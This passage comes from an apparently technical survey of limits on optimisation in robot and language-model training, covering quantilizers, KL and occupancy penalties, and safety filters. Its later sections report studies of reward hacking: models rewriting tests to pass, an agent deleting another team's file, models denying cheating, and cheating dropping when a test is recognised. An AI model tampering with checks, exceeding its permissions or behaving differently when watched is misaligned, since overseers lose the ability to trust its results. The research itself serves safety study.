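The full version averaged 89.9%, 2.4 times the base policy's average. It also finished the tasks 36.8% faster than the base policy, compared with 19% faster for the correction alone.

The fairest test of steering compares the full version with the correction alone, because the two differ only in steering. Steering raised the average by 30 points, mostly through gains on the lightbulb, plate and pouring tasks. In these tasks, a small correction could not make an attempt succeed when the base policy had chosen a poor approach.

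The averages are more reliable than the individual rows. A policy with a true success rate of only 69% would still have a 5% chance of screwing in the lightbulb in all eight trials. The real tests were also easier than the simulated ones in some ways. For example, the lightbulb and the credit card were always in the same position.

### Where the demonstrations were too narrow

SCORE worked better when the base policy had learned more kinds of behaviour, even if that policy rarely succeeded on its own. The researchers trained two base policies for the cube task on the same 70 good demonstrations. One also learned from 40 more good grasps, and the other from 40 recordings of a failed grasp followed by a retry. Before steering, the two did about equally well. After steering, the first succeeded 40% of the time and the second 100%, because the second had learned to recover from a miss.

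In another test, all 40 demonstrations took place on the right side of the table, and the steered policy failed on the left. Adding ten clumsy movements towards objects on the left, none of which ended in a successful grasp, raised its success rate from 30% to 64%.

Steering could also adapt a policy to a new object if the policy already had a suitable grasp. The bottle policy occasionally pinched the bottle's neck. After steering in a simulated scene with a carrot, it picked up a real carrot 67% of the time. The cup policy never pinched, so steering it towards the carrot failed. When the researchers put two extra cubes next to the bottle, the base policy failed completely. Steering raised its success rate to 56%, but only on one side of the table.

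A robot may have the right skill even if changing the noise can't bring it out. In one scene from *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), the robot was told to pick up a pack of butter, but its base policy picked up another object with all 32 random draws of noise. With CDS, another steering method, it picked up the butter with 26 of the 32 draws.

### Whether everything within the support is safe

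The second result guarantees a good return but not safety, because "realisable" means only that something can happen. This robot drove its thumb into a table, so that motion was realisable. If an action completes the task but damages the hand, and the reward ignores the damage, the action still counts as a success under the guarantee.

A flow policy can also produce actions that nobody demonstrated. The noise comes from a normal distribution, which allows any value, but the network rarely sees extreme values during training. Wagenmaker and colleagues warn that its output may be unreliable for those values, so they restrict the noise to a fixed range. When Zhang and colleagues removed such bounds from their own method, it learned nothing. They also note that, even with bounds, a steered policy inherits any mistakes the base policy learned.

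Simsir and Oguz (2026), in *Lagrangian Perturbation Diffusion Steering*, observed the problem in the simulated HalfCheetah. As training went on, the steering policy chose larger and larger noise, and performance fell. Their remedy is again a distance limit, but on how far the steering policy may shift the noise rather than the action. With steering trained in simulation under this limit, a real Franka arm placed a cube correctly in 33 of 40 trials, up from 18, and hung up a mug in 17 of 20, up from 11.

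A support limit also applies to each action separately. Suppose the base policy presses hard on an object at 5% of time steps, and a single hard press is harmless. If the choices are independent, it would press hard ten times in a row about once in 10 trillion attempts, so nobody would have seen what that does to the finger. The support limit would still allow a steering policy to press hard at every step.

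Yu and colleagues report that SCORE's failures mostly came from imprecision, such as spilling the ball or letting the card slip, and not from dangerous motions. This is encouraging, but the full version had only 121 real trials. Even if none had involved dangerous motions, their true rate could be as high as 2.4%.

A support limit's greatest weakness is that it does not protect against bad actions that the base policy takes occasionally. Suppose the operator in the earlier example had once slammed the hand down, and the base policy had learned to do so 1% of the time. The slam would then be within the support, and training would choose it every time because the simulator scores it above the pinch. The limit of 20 percentage points, which did worse in the original example, would have kept the slam to at most 21%.

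## Quantilizers and other limits on departing from a trusted policy

A support limit restricts which actions a policy can take, but not how often. A *quantilizer*, which the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, instead limits how much more often the agent can take an action than a trusted policy does. It chooses an action in four steps:

1. Start with a reference distribution, which gives each action a probability. This could be the base policy or a record of what people do.
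2. Rank the actions by expected utility, which here means predicted return.
3. Go down the ranking until the reference probabilities add up to a chosen fraction, q. If the last action doesn't fit completely, count only the part that fits.
4. Draw one of the selected actions at random, in proportion to its reference probability.

With q = 1 the agent simply imitates the reference policy, and as q approaches 0 it always takes the top-ranked action.

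Suppose the robot hand's base policy pinches 5% of the time, grabs 94% and slams 1%. As before, the pinch works in 95% of attempts and the grab in 30%. The slam always works in simulation but never in reality.

| q | Pinch | Grab | Slam | Simulated success | Real success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (base policy) | 5% | 94% | 1% | 34% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 40% | 10% | 70% | 60% |
| 0.05 | 80% | 0% | 20% | 96% | 76% |
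| 0.02 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 98% | 48% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

At q = 0.05 the robot succeeds more than twice as often as the base policy. But simulated success keeps rising as q falls, so an engineer who chose q by simulated success would end up with the slam.

### Why expected harm grows by at most 1/q

Let P(a) be the probability that the reference policy takes action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer takes it. An action that lies wholly within the top fraction has Q(a) = P(a)/q. Every other action has a lower Q(a), usually zero. So for every action,

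Q(a) ≤ P(a)/q

Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which can be zero but not negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (expected harm of the reference policy)/q

If the reference policy chooses a disastrous action once in 1,000,000 draws, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses it at most once in 10,000. This limit holds even if the designer doesn't know which action is disastrous. In the table, the slam's probability reaches its limit in every row because the simulator ranks the slam first. If harm were unrelated to the ranking, the quantilizer would do no more harm on average than the reference policy.

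Best-of-N selection has a similar guarantee. An action can be selected only if it is among the N draws, so its probability of being selected is at most N × P(a). In the earlier example with one overrated plan in 1,000, a planner with 256 candidates found one 23% of the time, just under the limit of 25.6%. Under the same limit, a quantilizer achieves a slightly higher average score because it gives all the extra probability to the highest-ranked actions. If scores follow a standard normal distribution, the best of 100 candidates scores 2.51 on average, and a draw from the top 1% scores 2.67.

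### Many choices in a row

The guarantee covers one choice. Over 1,000 independent choices, a one-in-10,000 risk of disaster per choice adds up to a 9.5% chance of at least one disaster, compared with 0.1% for the reference policy.

The limit weakens much faster if the harm takes several steps. Suppose a finger breaks after three hard presses in a row, and the reference policy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of pressing hard at each step, independently of the other steps. It would break the finger in one in a billion three-step attempts. A quantilizer that makes each choice with q = 0.01 could have a 1 in 10 chance of pressing hard at each step, and so break the finger in one attempt in 1,000. The risk has grown by a factor of a million, which is 1/q³. Over T steps, the factor can be as large as 1/qᵀ.

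The designer can restore the original limit by ranking whole plans instead of single actions, but this gives up most of the benefit of searching. Suppose each of 100 steps adds a normally distributed amount with standard deviation 1 to a plan's score. Choosing every action from its own top 1% raises the total by 267 on average. Choosing a whole plan from the top 1% of plans raises it by only 27, because good and bad steps mostly cancel within a plan.

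A quantilizer also can't reliably take a good action that the reference policy rarely takes. If strong players would choose AlphaGo's shoulder hit once in 10,000 games, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would play it at most once in 100 games. And the reference policy has to be very safe. If it does harm once in 200 choices, the same quantilizer might do harm half the time.

### The KL penalty

Developers of language models usually limit departure with a penalty instead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they fit a scorer to people's comparisons and then train the model to maximise

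average score − β × KL(π‖π₀)

Here π₀ is the original model, π is the trained one, and β sets the strength of the penalty. For each answer, the KL divergence multiplies its new probability by the logarithm of how many times more likely it has become, and adds up the results:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(x) log(π(x)/π₀(x))

The best policy under this penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(score/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. MPPI weights plans in the same exponential way, with β as the temperature. Unlike a quantilizer, this policy has no fixed limit on how much more likely an answer can become.

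Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty can fail completely if the scorer's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. In that case, there are policies with arbitrarily high average scores and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original model.

To see how, suppose the original model gives an overrated answer with a score of t once in every t³ attempts, and the new policy gives it once in every t attempts. This raises the average score by about 1, whatever t is. The last column shows the KL divergence if the original model instead gave the answer as rarely as a standard normal distribution gives a score above t.

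| Score of the overrated answer, t | Chance in the original model | Chance in the new policy | KL divergence | KL divergence with a normal tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.37 | 5 |
| 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 500 |

With a heavy tail, the KL divergence shrinks as t grows because the new policy departs from the old one less and less often, and the logarithm in the divergence grows too slowly to offset this. At t = 1,000 the policy answers as it did before in 99.9% of cases, so it is hardly more useful, yet its average score is one point higher. Giving the high-scoring answer twice as often is enough to double the gain. Kwa and colleagues call it "catastrophic Goodhart" when a policy gets a very high score with no more true value than before.

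Training will not necessarily find a bad policy of this kind. The researchers think the score and the KL divergence would more likely both keep growing, which could still bring real improvement. They are more worried about systems that hold the KL divergence to a fixed limit. Once the average score is large, a policy can raise it further within the limit by cheating more severely and letting the quality of its other answers decline.

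### What heavy tails do to a quantilizer

A quantilizer's usefulness depends on the scorer's errors, though its limit on harm doesn't. Kwa and colleagues also study a policy that, like a quantilizer, keeps only answers above a threshold score, where a higher threshold corresponds to a smaller q. They prove that if the errors are independent of true value and have a much heavier tail than true value does, the average true value of the remaining answers falls back to the original average as the threshold rises.

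The next table gives an example in which true values are normally distributed around 0 with standard deviation 1. The heavy-tailed errors follow a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, and the normal errors have a standard deviation of 1.

| Share of answers kept, q | Average true value, normal errors | Average true value, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 1.5 | 0.9 |
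| 0.11% | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| 0.00011% | 3.5 | 0.03 |

With heavy-tailed errors, almost every answer with an extreme score got it from an extreme error, so being more selective removes the good answers.

### Whether real scorers have heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues examined the distribution of scores from two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 strings of random text looked roughly normally distributed, as did the larger model's scores for 16,000 strings written by the chat model Llama 2. The larger model's scores for random text were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

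Random samples rarely include extreme scores, so the researchers also ran an automated search for strings that the larger model scores too highly. The best string scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and the chat model would almost never write it. A policy that output this string 1% of the time would raise the average score by about 0.02, with a KL divergence of 13.35. Best-of-N selection with 1.7 million candidates has roughly the same divergence.

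This is fairly good evidence that catastrophic Goodhart was not a problem for these two models. It is weaker evidence about larger scorers or robot planners. A search also can't cover all of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings.

Light tails don't guarantee safety either. Kwa and colleagues prove that true value grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens, provided that errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and that true value has no upper limit. But errors often depend on true value. Suppose true values are normally distributed, and the scorer makes large, normally distributed errors on mediocre answers (those worth between −1 and 1) but none on the rest. A very high score is then much more likely to come from a mediocre answer with a large error than from an excellent answer, so average true value ends up at no more than 1. (The paper puts the limit at 0, but the highest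 scores come from answers near the top of the mediocre range, so the limit is 1.) Kwa and colleagues suggest that this kind of dependence explains why Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw true reward fall under strong optimisation.

A developer can rule out heavy tails by clipping scores to a fixed range, but clipping can also remove the incentive to avoid larger losses. For example, a share-trading agent with a clipped reward could receive the same penalty for losing a thousand dollars as for losing a million.

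### Limiting the states an agent visits

A penalty on actions can also fail to reflect how much a new policy changes where the agent ends up. Suppose a robot takes 100 steps, each to the left or the right, and the base policy chooses each direction half the time. A new policy goes right 60% of the time. The KL divergence is only 0.02 at each step, but the chance of finishing at least 20 steps to the right rises from 3% to 54%. Now suppose the robot must pass a pillar and ends up in the same place whichever side it takes. If the base policy takes each side half the time and the new policy always goes left, the KL divergence of that choice is 0.69, more than 30 times the per-step figure in the first example.

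In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan therefore limit changes in the *occupancy measure*, the share of time a policy spends taking each action in each state, with later steps discounted. A policy's return is proportional to its average reward over this distribution, so policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same return under any reward function.

They define reward hacking as a loss of true reward relative to the base policy, and apply the definition to proxies that start out correlated with the true reward. A proxy is *r-correlated* if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Average speed is such a proxy under ordinary human driving, because faster traffic usually means shorter commutes. The proxy can be very wrong about situations that the base policy rarely reaches, such as a car stopping on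 the ramp forever.

The definition leads to a guarantee:

1. Rescale both rewards so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the base policy's visits.
2. The proxy is then r × (true reward) + √(1 − r²) × Z, where Z is an error that has the same average and standard deviation and is uncorrelated with the true reward.
3. Let χ² be the chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures of the new policy and the base policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can raise the average of Z by at most √χ².
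4. Rearranging gives

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √χ²) / r

Suppose a new policy raises the proxy by 0.9 standard deviations, with a χ² divergence of 1. If r is 0.8, the true reward rises by at least 0.38 standard deviations. If r is 0.4, this lower bound is slightly below zero, so the policy might be worse than the base policy. A better proxy therefore needs a weaker penalty, but setting the penalty requires estimating r, which takes some knowledge of the true reward.

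The chi-squared (χ²) divergence, which also underlies Bakshi and Bose's planning rule, rises sharply when a rare answer becomes much more likely. In the heavy-tailed example, the KL divergence fell from 0.37 to 0.01 as the overrated answer became rarer, but the χ² divergence would rise from about 10 to 1,000 because it grows with the square of how many times more likely an answer becomes. Limiting the χ² divergence therefore prevents a tiny departure from producing a huge average score, provided that scores have a finite variance under the base policy.

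Nobody can calculate an occupancy measure directly for a complicated task, so Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan train a second network to tell the new policy's states and actions from the base policy's, and estimate the divergence from how well it does. They tested this on the traffic, epidemic and diabetes tasks from Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt's study and on training a language model with human feedback. They report that limiting divergence in occupancy measure led to higher true reward than limiting divergence in actions in every environment. In some environments, they struggled to find any strength of action penalty that prevented reward hacking and still allowed much improvement. The χ² penalty was also less sensitive to its strength than a KL penalty and often led to higher true reward.

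### A trusted policy that already cheats

All these limits depend on the reference policy behaving well. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily it can learn to cheat from its initial training data.

In their task, a language model must combine given numbers into a sum that equals a target. It receives one file for its answer and another that tests the answer, and it can edit both. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes. The true reward is 1 only if the arithmetic is right for the original numbers, so the researchers can count exactly how often a model cheats.

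Developers often prepare a model for reinforcement learning by training it to imitate a stronger one. Khalifa and colleagues collected 16,000 attempts by OpenAI's o4-mini and, as is common, kept only the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, or fewer than 200, had passed by cheating. When o4-mini couldn't find a solution, it sometimes edited the test, although nobody had asked it to cheat.

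After imitating this data, models almost never cheated. Reinforcement learning on the proxy reward then made some of them cheat much more often within 100 training steps. Qwen2.5-7B ended up cheating in 96% of attempts when it always gave its most likely output, and in 85% when it sampled its outputs at random. It nearly always cheated by rewriting the test to accept any answer. It also cheated more on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. Of its solutions that passed the visible tests, 38% involved cheating, up from 3% before any of this training.

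Not every model responded this way. Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero, and two smaller models stayed below 20%. In a separate experiment with 2,000 examples, a higher share of cheating examples made three small models start cheating sooner.

When the researchers removed the cheating examples before the imitation stage and repeated the same reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B's cheating stayed near zero. It solved about 78% of the problems honestly, more than with any other remedy they tried. They tested this remedy only on Qwen2.5-7B, which had not learned to cheat when it went straight to reinforcement learning. Two of the eight models that skipped the imitation stage learned to cheat without seeing any examples of it, so removing the examples does not guarantee that a model won't cheat.

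Filtering by true reward was easy here because a computer can check the arithmetic. Where a computer can't check the answers, the researchers recommend penalizing the model during training whenever it tampers with a file, which a simple comparison of the files can detect. Penalties kept cheating below 20% and let honest performance recover. Strict instructions not to edit the tests also reduced cheating, but the model stopped solving any problems.

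A quantilizer would have limited the damage but would not have removed its cause. If a reference policy cheats in 1.2% of attempts and cheating always scores highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 cheats in 12% of attempts, and one with q = 0.01 cheats in all of them.

### How often current language models cheat

Most leading language models still cheat far too often to serve as a quantilizer's reference policy. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a set of independent safety tests, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using.

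The table combines results that Gray Swan published with others reported in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
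| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Even at GPT-6.2 Astra's cheating rate, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could cheat in 80% of runs if cheating scored highest. The results don't show why some models cheat less, so they are not evidence for clean starting data or for any kind of penalty.

The rates also depend heavily on the test. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that the testing organisation METR found earlier in 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at an early set of tasks called MirrorCode. Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) reports that in July the UK AI Security Institute caught all five leading models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

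A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. In a quick, tentative experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task, telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's fell only from 57% to 53%. A low cheating rate on a recognisable test could therefore understate how often a model cheats in ordinary use.

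### Checking each experience instead of the policy

If no existing policy is good enough to serve as a reference, a designer can try to control what the agent learns from. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, propose a method (MCVL) that needs no reference policy and doesn't limit how far the agent's behaviour can change. It checks each new experience, consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state, before the agent learns from it:

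1. If the reward is close to what the agent's learned reward model predicted, accept the experience without further checks.
2. Otherwise, make two copies of the agent. Train one with the new experience and the other without it, for the same number of steps.
3. Estimate the return of both copies with the agent's current reward model and value function, which stay fixed during the comparison.
4. Accept the experience if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other. If not, discard it and restart the episode.

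In one of their small grid worlds, an agent should move a box upwards, but a cell at the bottom gives a false reward of 5 points. An agent that learns from this reward returns to the cell repeatedly, which pushes the box down. With MCVL, the agent's current estimates still favour moving the box up, so the copy that learned about the cell scores lower on them, and the agent discards the experience. In a version where collecting the 5 points doesn't interfere with the box, the MCVL agent accepts the reward.

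If the estimated return of each copy is wrong by at most ε, the estimated difference between them is wrong by at most 2ε. MCVL therefore rejects any experience that would lower the true return by more than 2ε, and never rejects one that would raise it by more than 2ε. Like the quantilizer's limit, this bound applies to one decision at a time, so small losses could in principle add up over many accepted experiences.

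Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL on four grid worlds and three simulated robots with false rewards built in. The standard learning algorithms exploited the false rewards, while agents using MCVL performed about as well as those trained on the true reward. For the simulated robots, an agent that stopped learning after its initial training did much worse, so MCVL did not succeed merely by blocking all change.

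Checking an experience takes a lot of work, because it requires training two copies and trying both out. In most of the tests, these trials took place in the true environment, which would be risky with a physical robot.

MCVL also needs starting data without any cheating, so that its first estimates reflect the intended task. For the grid worlds, the researchers collected this data in versions with the false reward removed. In Absent Supervisor, where Çağatan and Zhao's fixes had failed, the supervisor was always present in the starting version, so the agent had already learned that the shortcut is penalised. A designer has to find the fault before building such a version.

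The robot tasks needed less preparation because random movements almost never triggered the false reward. One robot arm had to stay in a small region for 15 frames in a row to earn a false 50 points. Data from random movements was therefore enough to train the first estimates. If the false reward had been easy to find by accident, that data would probably have included it, and the agent would have learned to value it from the start.

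## Safety filters that override a planner's actions

A *safety filter* checks each action the planner proposes and replaces any that could lead to an unsafe state. To build one, designers need a list of unsafe states, a model that predicts where each action leads, and a trusted way to stay out of danger, such as braking to a halt. Unlike a quantilizer, a safety filter doesn't need a trusted policy that can already do the whole task fairly well.

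### Penalties, budgets and limits at every step

Designers can also discourage danger without a filter, by defining a cost c(s, a) that is positive when something bad happens. The simplest method subtracts this cost from the reward, so the agent maximises

J_r(π) − λJ_c(π)

Here J_r is the policy's expected return, J_c is its expected discounted sum of costs, and λ is the weight on each unit of cost. Suppose a delivery car gains 1 point per trip by cutting a corner, which causes a crash once in 10,000 trips, and the penalty for a crash is 1,000 points. The expected penalty is 0.1 points per trip, so cutting the corner gains 0.9 points on average. A penalty above 10,000 points would turn this into an average loss, but the agent would need an accurate estimate of the crash risk to avoid the shortcut, and it has a 90% chance of completing its first 1,000 trips without a crash.

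A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) replaces the price with a budget, d:

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

Extra reward can no longer make up for exceeding the budget. But J_c is an average, so if a crash has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.001, the car may crash on one trip in 1,000. Discounting can even permit a certain crash. With γ = 0.99, a cost of 1 after 500 steps counts for only 0.0066, so a policy that always crashes at that point would stay within a budget of 0.01. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, class the limits in a CMDP as soft constraints.

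A stricter rule requires the agent to stay out of the unsafe states at every step. The survey *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives collision avoidance for autonomous cars as an example. Limiting the *expected* cost at each step would not be enough. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) points out that such a limit does not control how bad individual violations can be. If random disturbances can be arbitrarily large, no controller can rule out every violation, so designers have to settle for a high probability of safety.

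An agent also can't learn such a rule safely by trial and error alone. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) notes that nobody can guarantee safety at every step of training without prior knowledge of how the environment responds to actions. A filter gets this knowledge from its model.

### Stopping distances and safe sets

A car travelling at 20 metres per second towards a wall 30 metres away can no longer avoid a crash if it has no room to steer and its brakes can slow it by at most 5 metres per second each second. A filter that checked only for contact with the wall would therefore act too late.

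A car travelling at speed v with braking deceleration b stops in a distance of v²/(2b). At 20 m/s and 5 m/s², this is 40 metres. The car's *safe set* contains every combination of distance and speed from which it can still stop in time, and the filter must keep the car in that set.

*Reachability analysis* calculates the largest such set for a given model by finding every state from which the system can keep avoiding danger. With 100 grid points per variable, a grid over distance and speed has 10,000 cells. The robot hand and arm that SCORE controlled have 23 joints, so a grid over their positions and speeds would have 10⁹² cells. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes reachability analysis as rigorous but too slow to use on complex systems in real time.

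A *control barrier function* is a cheaper tool. It is a formula, h, that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. For the car, with D for the distance to the wall, it can be the spare distance:

h = D − v²/(2b)

The filter allows this margin to shrink only at a rate proportional to what is left of it:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

If the car's acceleration is u, which is negative when it brakes, then dh/dt = −v(1 + u/b). Substituting this into the condition gives

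u ≤ b(αh/v − 1)

With α = 1 per second, the limits at 20 m/s are as follows.

| Distance to the wall | Margin, h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 40 m | +5 m/s² |
| 60 m | 20 m | 0 |
| 50 m | 10 m | −2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 | −5 m/s² |

The filter usually applies the permitted action closest to the planner's proposal, so it does nothing while the car is far from the wall and then brakes with increasing force. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) describes applications to cars and to robots that walk across stepping stones. Finding a suitable h is the hard part. The distance to the wall would not work by itself, because it is still positive when a crash has become unavoidable.

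### When the brakes are weaker than the model

If the real brakes give only 4 m/s², the car needs 50 metres to stop. A filter that waits until the last moment its model allows starts braking 40 metres from the wall, so the car hits the wall at √(20² − 2 × 4 × 40), or about 9 m/s. The gradual filter in the table starts braking at 60 metres if the planner tries to hold its speed. The car still hits the wall, though at only about 5 m/s, because the filter lets it use up distance that the weaker brakes need later.

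A designer who suspects weak brakes can set b to 4. If the real brakes give 5, the car is safe but starts braking 10 metres earlier than necessary. An error in the model matters more with a strong planner than a weak one. If speed earns reward, a strong planner will drive up to the edge of the safe set at every obstacle, where a small error does the most harm.

A fighter jet has provided a mild example of such an error. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a filter based on barrier functions on a modified F-16 in September 2024. It combined the pilot's command with that of a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn:

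command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

The weight λ was 1 at the edge of the safe set and fell exponentially with distance inside it. In 14 test scenarios, pilots tried to break the limits. When one pilot tried to climb above a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then descend below a floor of 18,700 feet, the jet stayed between those altitudes.

In another test, the filter had to keep the force on the pilot at or below 4 g. According to the researchers' simplified model, capping the command at 4 g would be enough. The filter never commanded more than that, but the measured force exceeded the limit by fractions of a g, which the researchers attribute to a lag between the command and the jet's response. The excess did no harm, but a similar error could matter more for a robot with only a few centimetres of clearance.

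### Shields that always keep a way out

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) describes a method (*MPS*) that checks each proposed action by simulation instead of calculating the whole safe set. It simulates a *backup policy*, such as full braking, from the state that the action would lead to. If the backup policy would bring the agent safely to rest, that state is *recoverable* and the agent may take the action. Otherwise the backup policy takes over.

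The proof of safety assumes that the agent starts in a recoverable state. The shield allows a proposed action only if the next state is also recoverable, and the backup policy leads from one recoverable state to another. The agent therefore always stays in a recoverable state, as long as the model is right.

The weakness of MPS is that the backup policy ignores the task. A robot that meets an obstacle brakes, tries the same route again and brakes again. Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add a planner that looks for a safe action that also makes progress. Their method, *DMPS*, chooses each action as follows:

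1. The learned policy proposes an action, and the shield predicts the next state.
2. The shield simulates the backup policy from there. If the state is recoverable, the agent takes the proposed action.
3. If not, a local planner searches sequences of five actions and keeps only those whose states are all recoverable. It picks the sequence with the highest predicted return, and the agent takes the first action.
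4. If the planner finds no such sequence, the backup policy takes over.

The planner looks only five steps ahead, so it adds the learned policy's estimate of the return from the last state. Because the planner searches only among recoverable states, an error in that estimate lowers the agent's reward without endangering it. Early in training, for example, agents got stuck after passing through a gate because the estimates did not yet guide them to the goal.

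Banerjee and colleagues tested DMPS on five simulated tasks with a fixed environment and eight with moving obstacles. In the hardest task, the agent has to pass through gaps in two thick, rotating, circular walls to reach the centre. They compared DMPS with MPS and three unshielded methods: TD3 with a penalty in the reward, CPO with a budget for violations, and PPO-Lagrangian with a penalty whose size is adjusted during training. The table averages each method's results over the eight tasks with moving obstacles.

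| Method | Shield calls per episode | Safety violations per episode | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMPS | 21.3 | – | 11.9 |
| MPS | 90.4 | – | 7.3 |
| TD3, penalty | – | 0.7 | −3.8 |
| CPO, budget | – | 4.0 | −9.6 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, adjustable penalty | – | 7.0 | −5.2 |

For the shielded agents, the researchers relied on the proof of safety and reported shield calls instead of violations. The unshielded agents earned negative returns on all of these tasks. According to Banerjee and colleagues, the harsh penalties for violations taught these agents to avoid both the obstacles and the goal.

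DMPS needed about a quarter as many shield calls as MPS. On one version of the double-wall task, MPS called its shield 240 times per episode and earned −0.9, because the backup policy kept pushing the agent back out of the first gap. DMPS made 24 calls and earned 13.0. An older shield, REVEL, requires a detailed worst-case model, so it was tested only in the fixed environments, where its average return was 0, compared with 28 for MPS and 36 for DMPS.

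The fixed environments were less favourable to shields in other respects. On a task with static obstacles, DMPS earned only 20 points, while CPO earned 33 and PPO-Lagrangian earned 34. However, CPO committed 0.9 violations per episode and PPO-Lagrangian committed 6.4.

DMPS requires a perfect model of a world without randomness. When the shield intervenes, the planner also takes 0.4 seconds per step, in which time a car at 20 m/s would travel 8 metres. Banerjee and colleagues used unoptimised Python code and expect a faster language and more processor cores to reduce this time greatly.

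### Safe actions that a shield rejects

A shield can be too cautious even with a perfect model. Suppose the car's planner is already steering around a stationary lorry. If the car would hit the lorry when braking in a straight line, MPS rejects the planner's action, even though the car would pass safely if it kept steering.

Kim and colleagues trace this problem to the test, which checks whether the backup manoeuvre would work, not whether the planner's plan is safe. A method called *gatekeeper* reduces the problem by testing several possible times for switching to the backup manoeuvre. It would let the car follow the planner past the lorry, because the car can brake on the empty road beyond. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper leaves the planner alone in every state where MPS does. MPS is the special case of gatekeeper that tests only one switching time.

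### Adding the simulator's uncertainty to the cost

These guarantees all assume an accurate model, but a robot trained in simulation faces a sim-to-real gap, meaning differences between the simulator and the real world. *SPiDR* addresses this gap during training instead of adding a filter. It trains the agent in a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) and raises the constraint cost wherever the simulator may be wrong.

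The approach rests on a bound. A policy's real cost is at most its average simulated cost plus

(γL/(1 − γ)) × (average gap between simulated and real next states)

where L measures how sharply future cost can change from one state to a nearby one. Nobody can calculate the gap without real data, so the method uses the disagreement between randomised simulators in its place. It trains the agent with the cost

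c̃(s, a) = c(s, a) + λv(s, a)

where v is the variance of the simulators' predictions of the next state. MOPO subtracts a similar penalty from the reward. Here the penalty uses up the safety budget, so the agent can't make up for uncertainty by earning more reward.

Suppose the cost budget is 1. A fast route has a simulated cost of 0.5, but SPiDR adds 0.8 because the simulators give different predictions of how far the car skids. A slow route has a simulated cost of 0.6, and SPiDR adds only 0.1. An agent trained with ordinary domain randomisation could take either route and would choose the fast one, whereas SPiDR's agent has to take the slow one.

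The researchers tested SPiDR in real trials on a remote-controlled race car (five per method) and a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot (ten per method). On both machines, policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation kept to the budget in simulation but far exceeded it in reality. SPiDR's policies kept to it in both simulation and reality. On the car, they also earned more reward because they drove more slowly and did not overshoot the target.

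Making the simulators more varied did not have the same effect. In a simulated version of the car task, policies trained with ordinary randomisation still exceeded the budget when the range of throttle settings was 0.1–0.9 instead of 0.4–0.6.

As with other ensembles, an error that all the simulators share, such as brakes that are too strong, does not raise the cost. The guarantee assumes that the real world is close to the simulated ones, and it limits only the expected cost.

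### Exploring from a cautious policy

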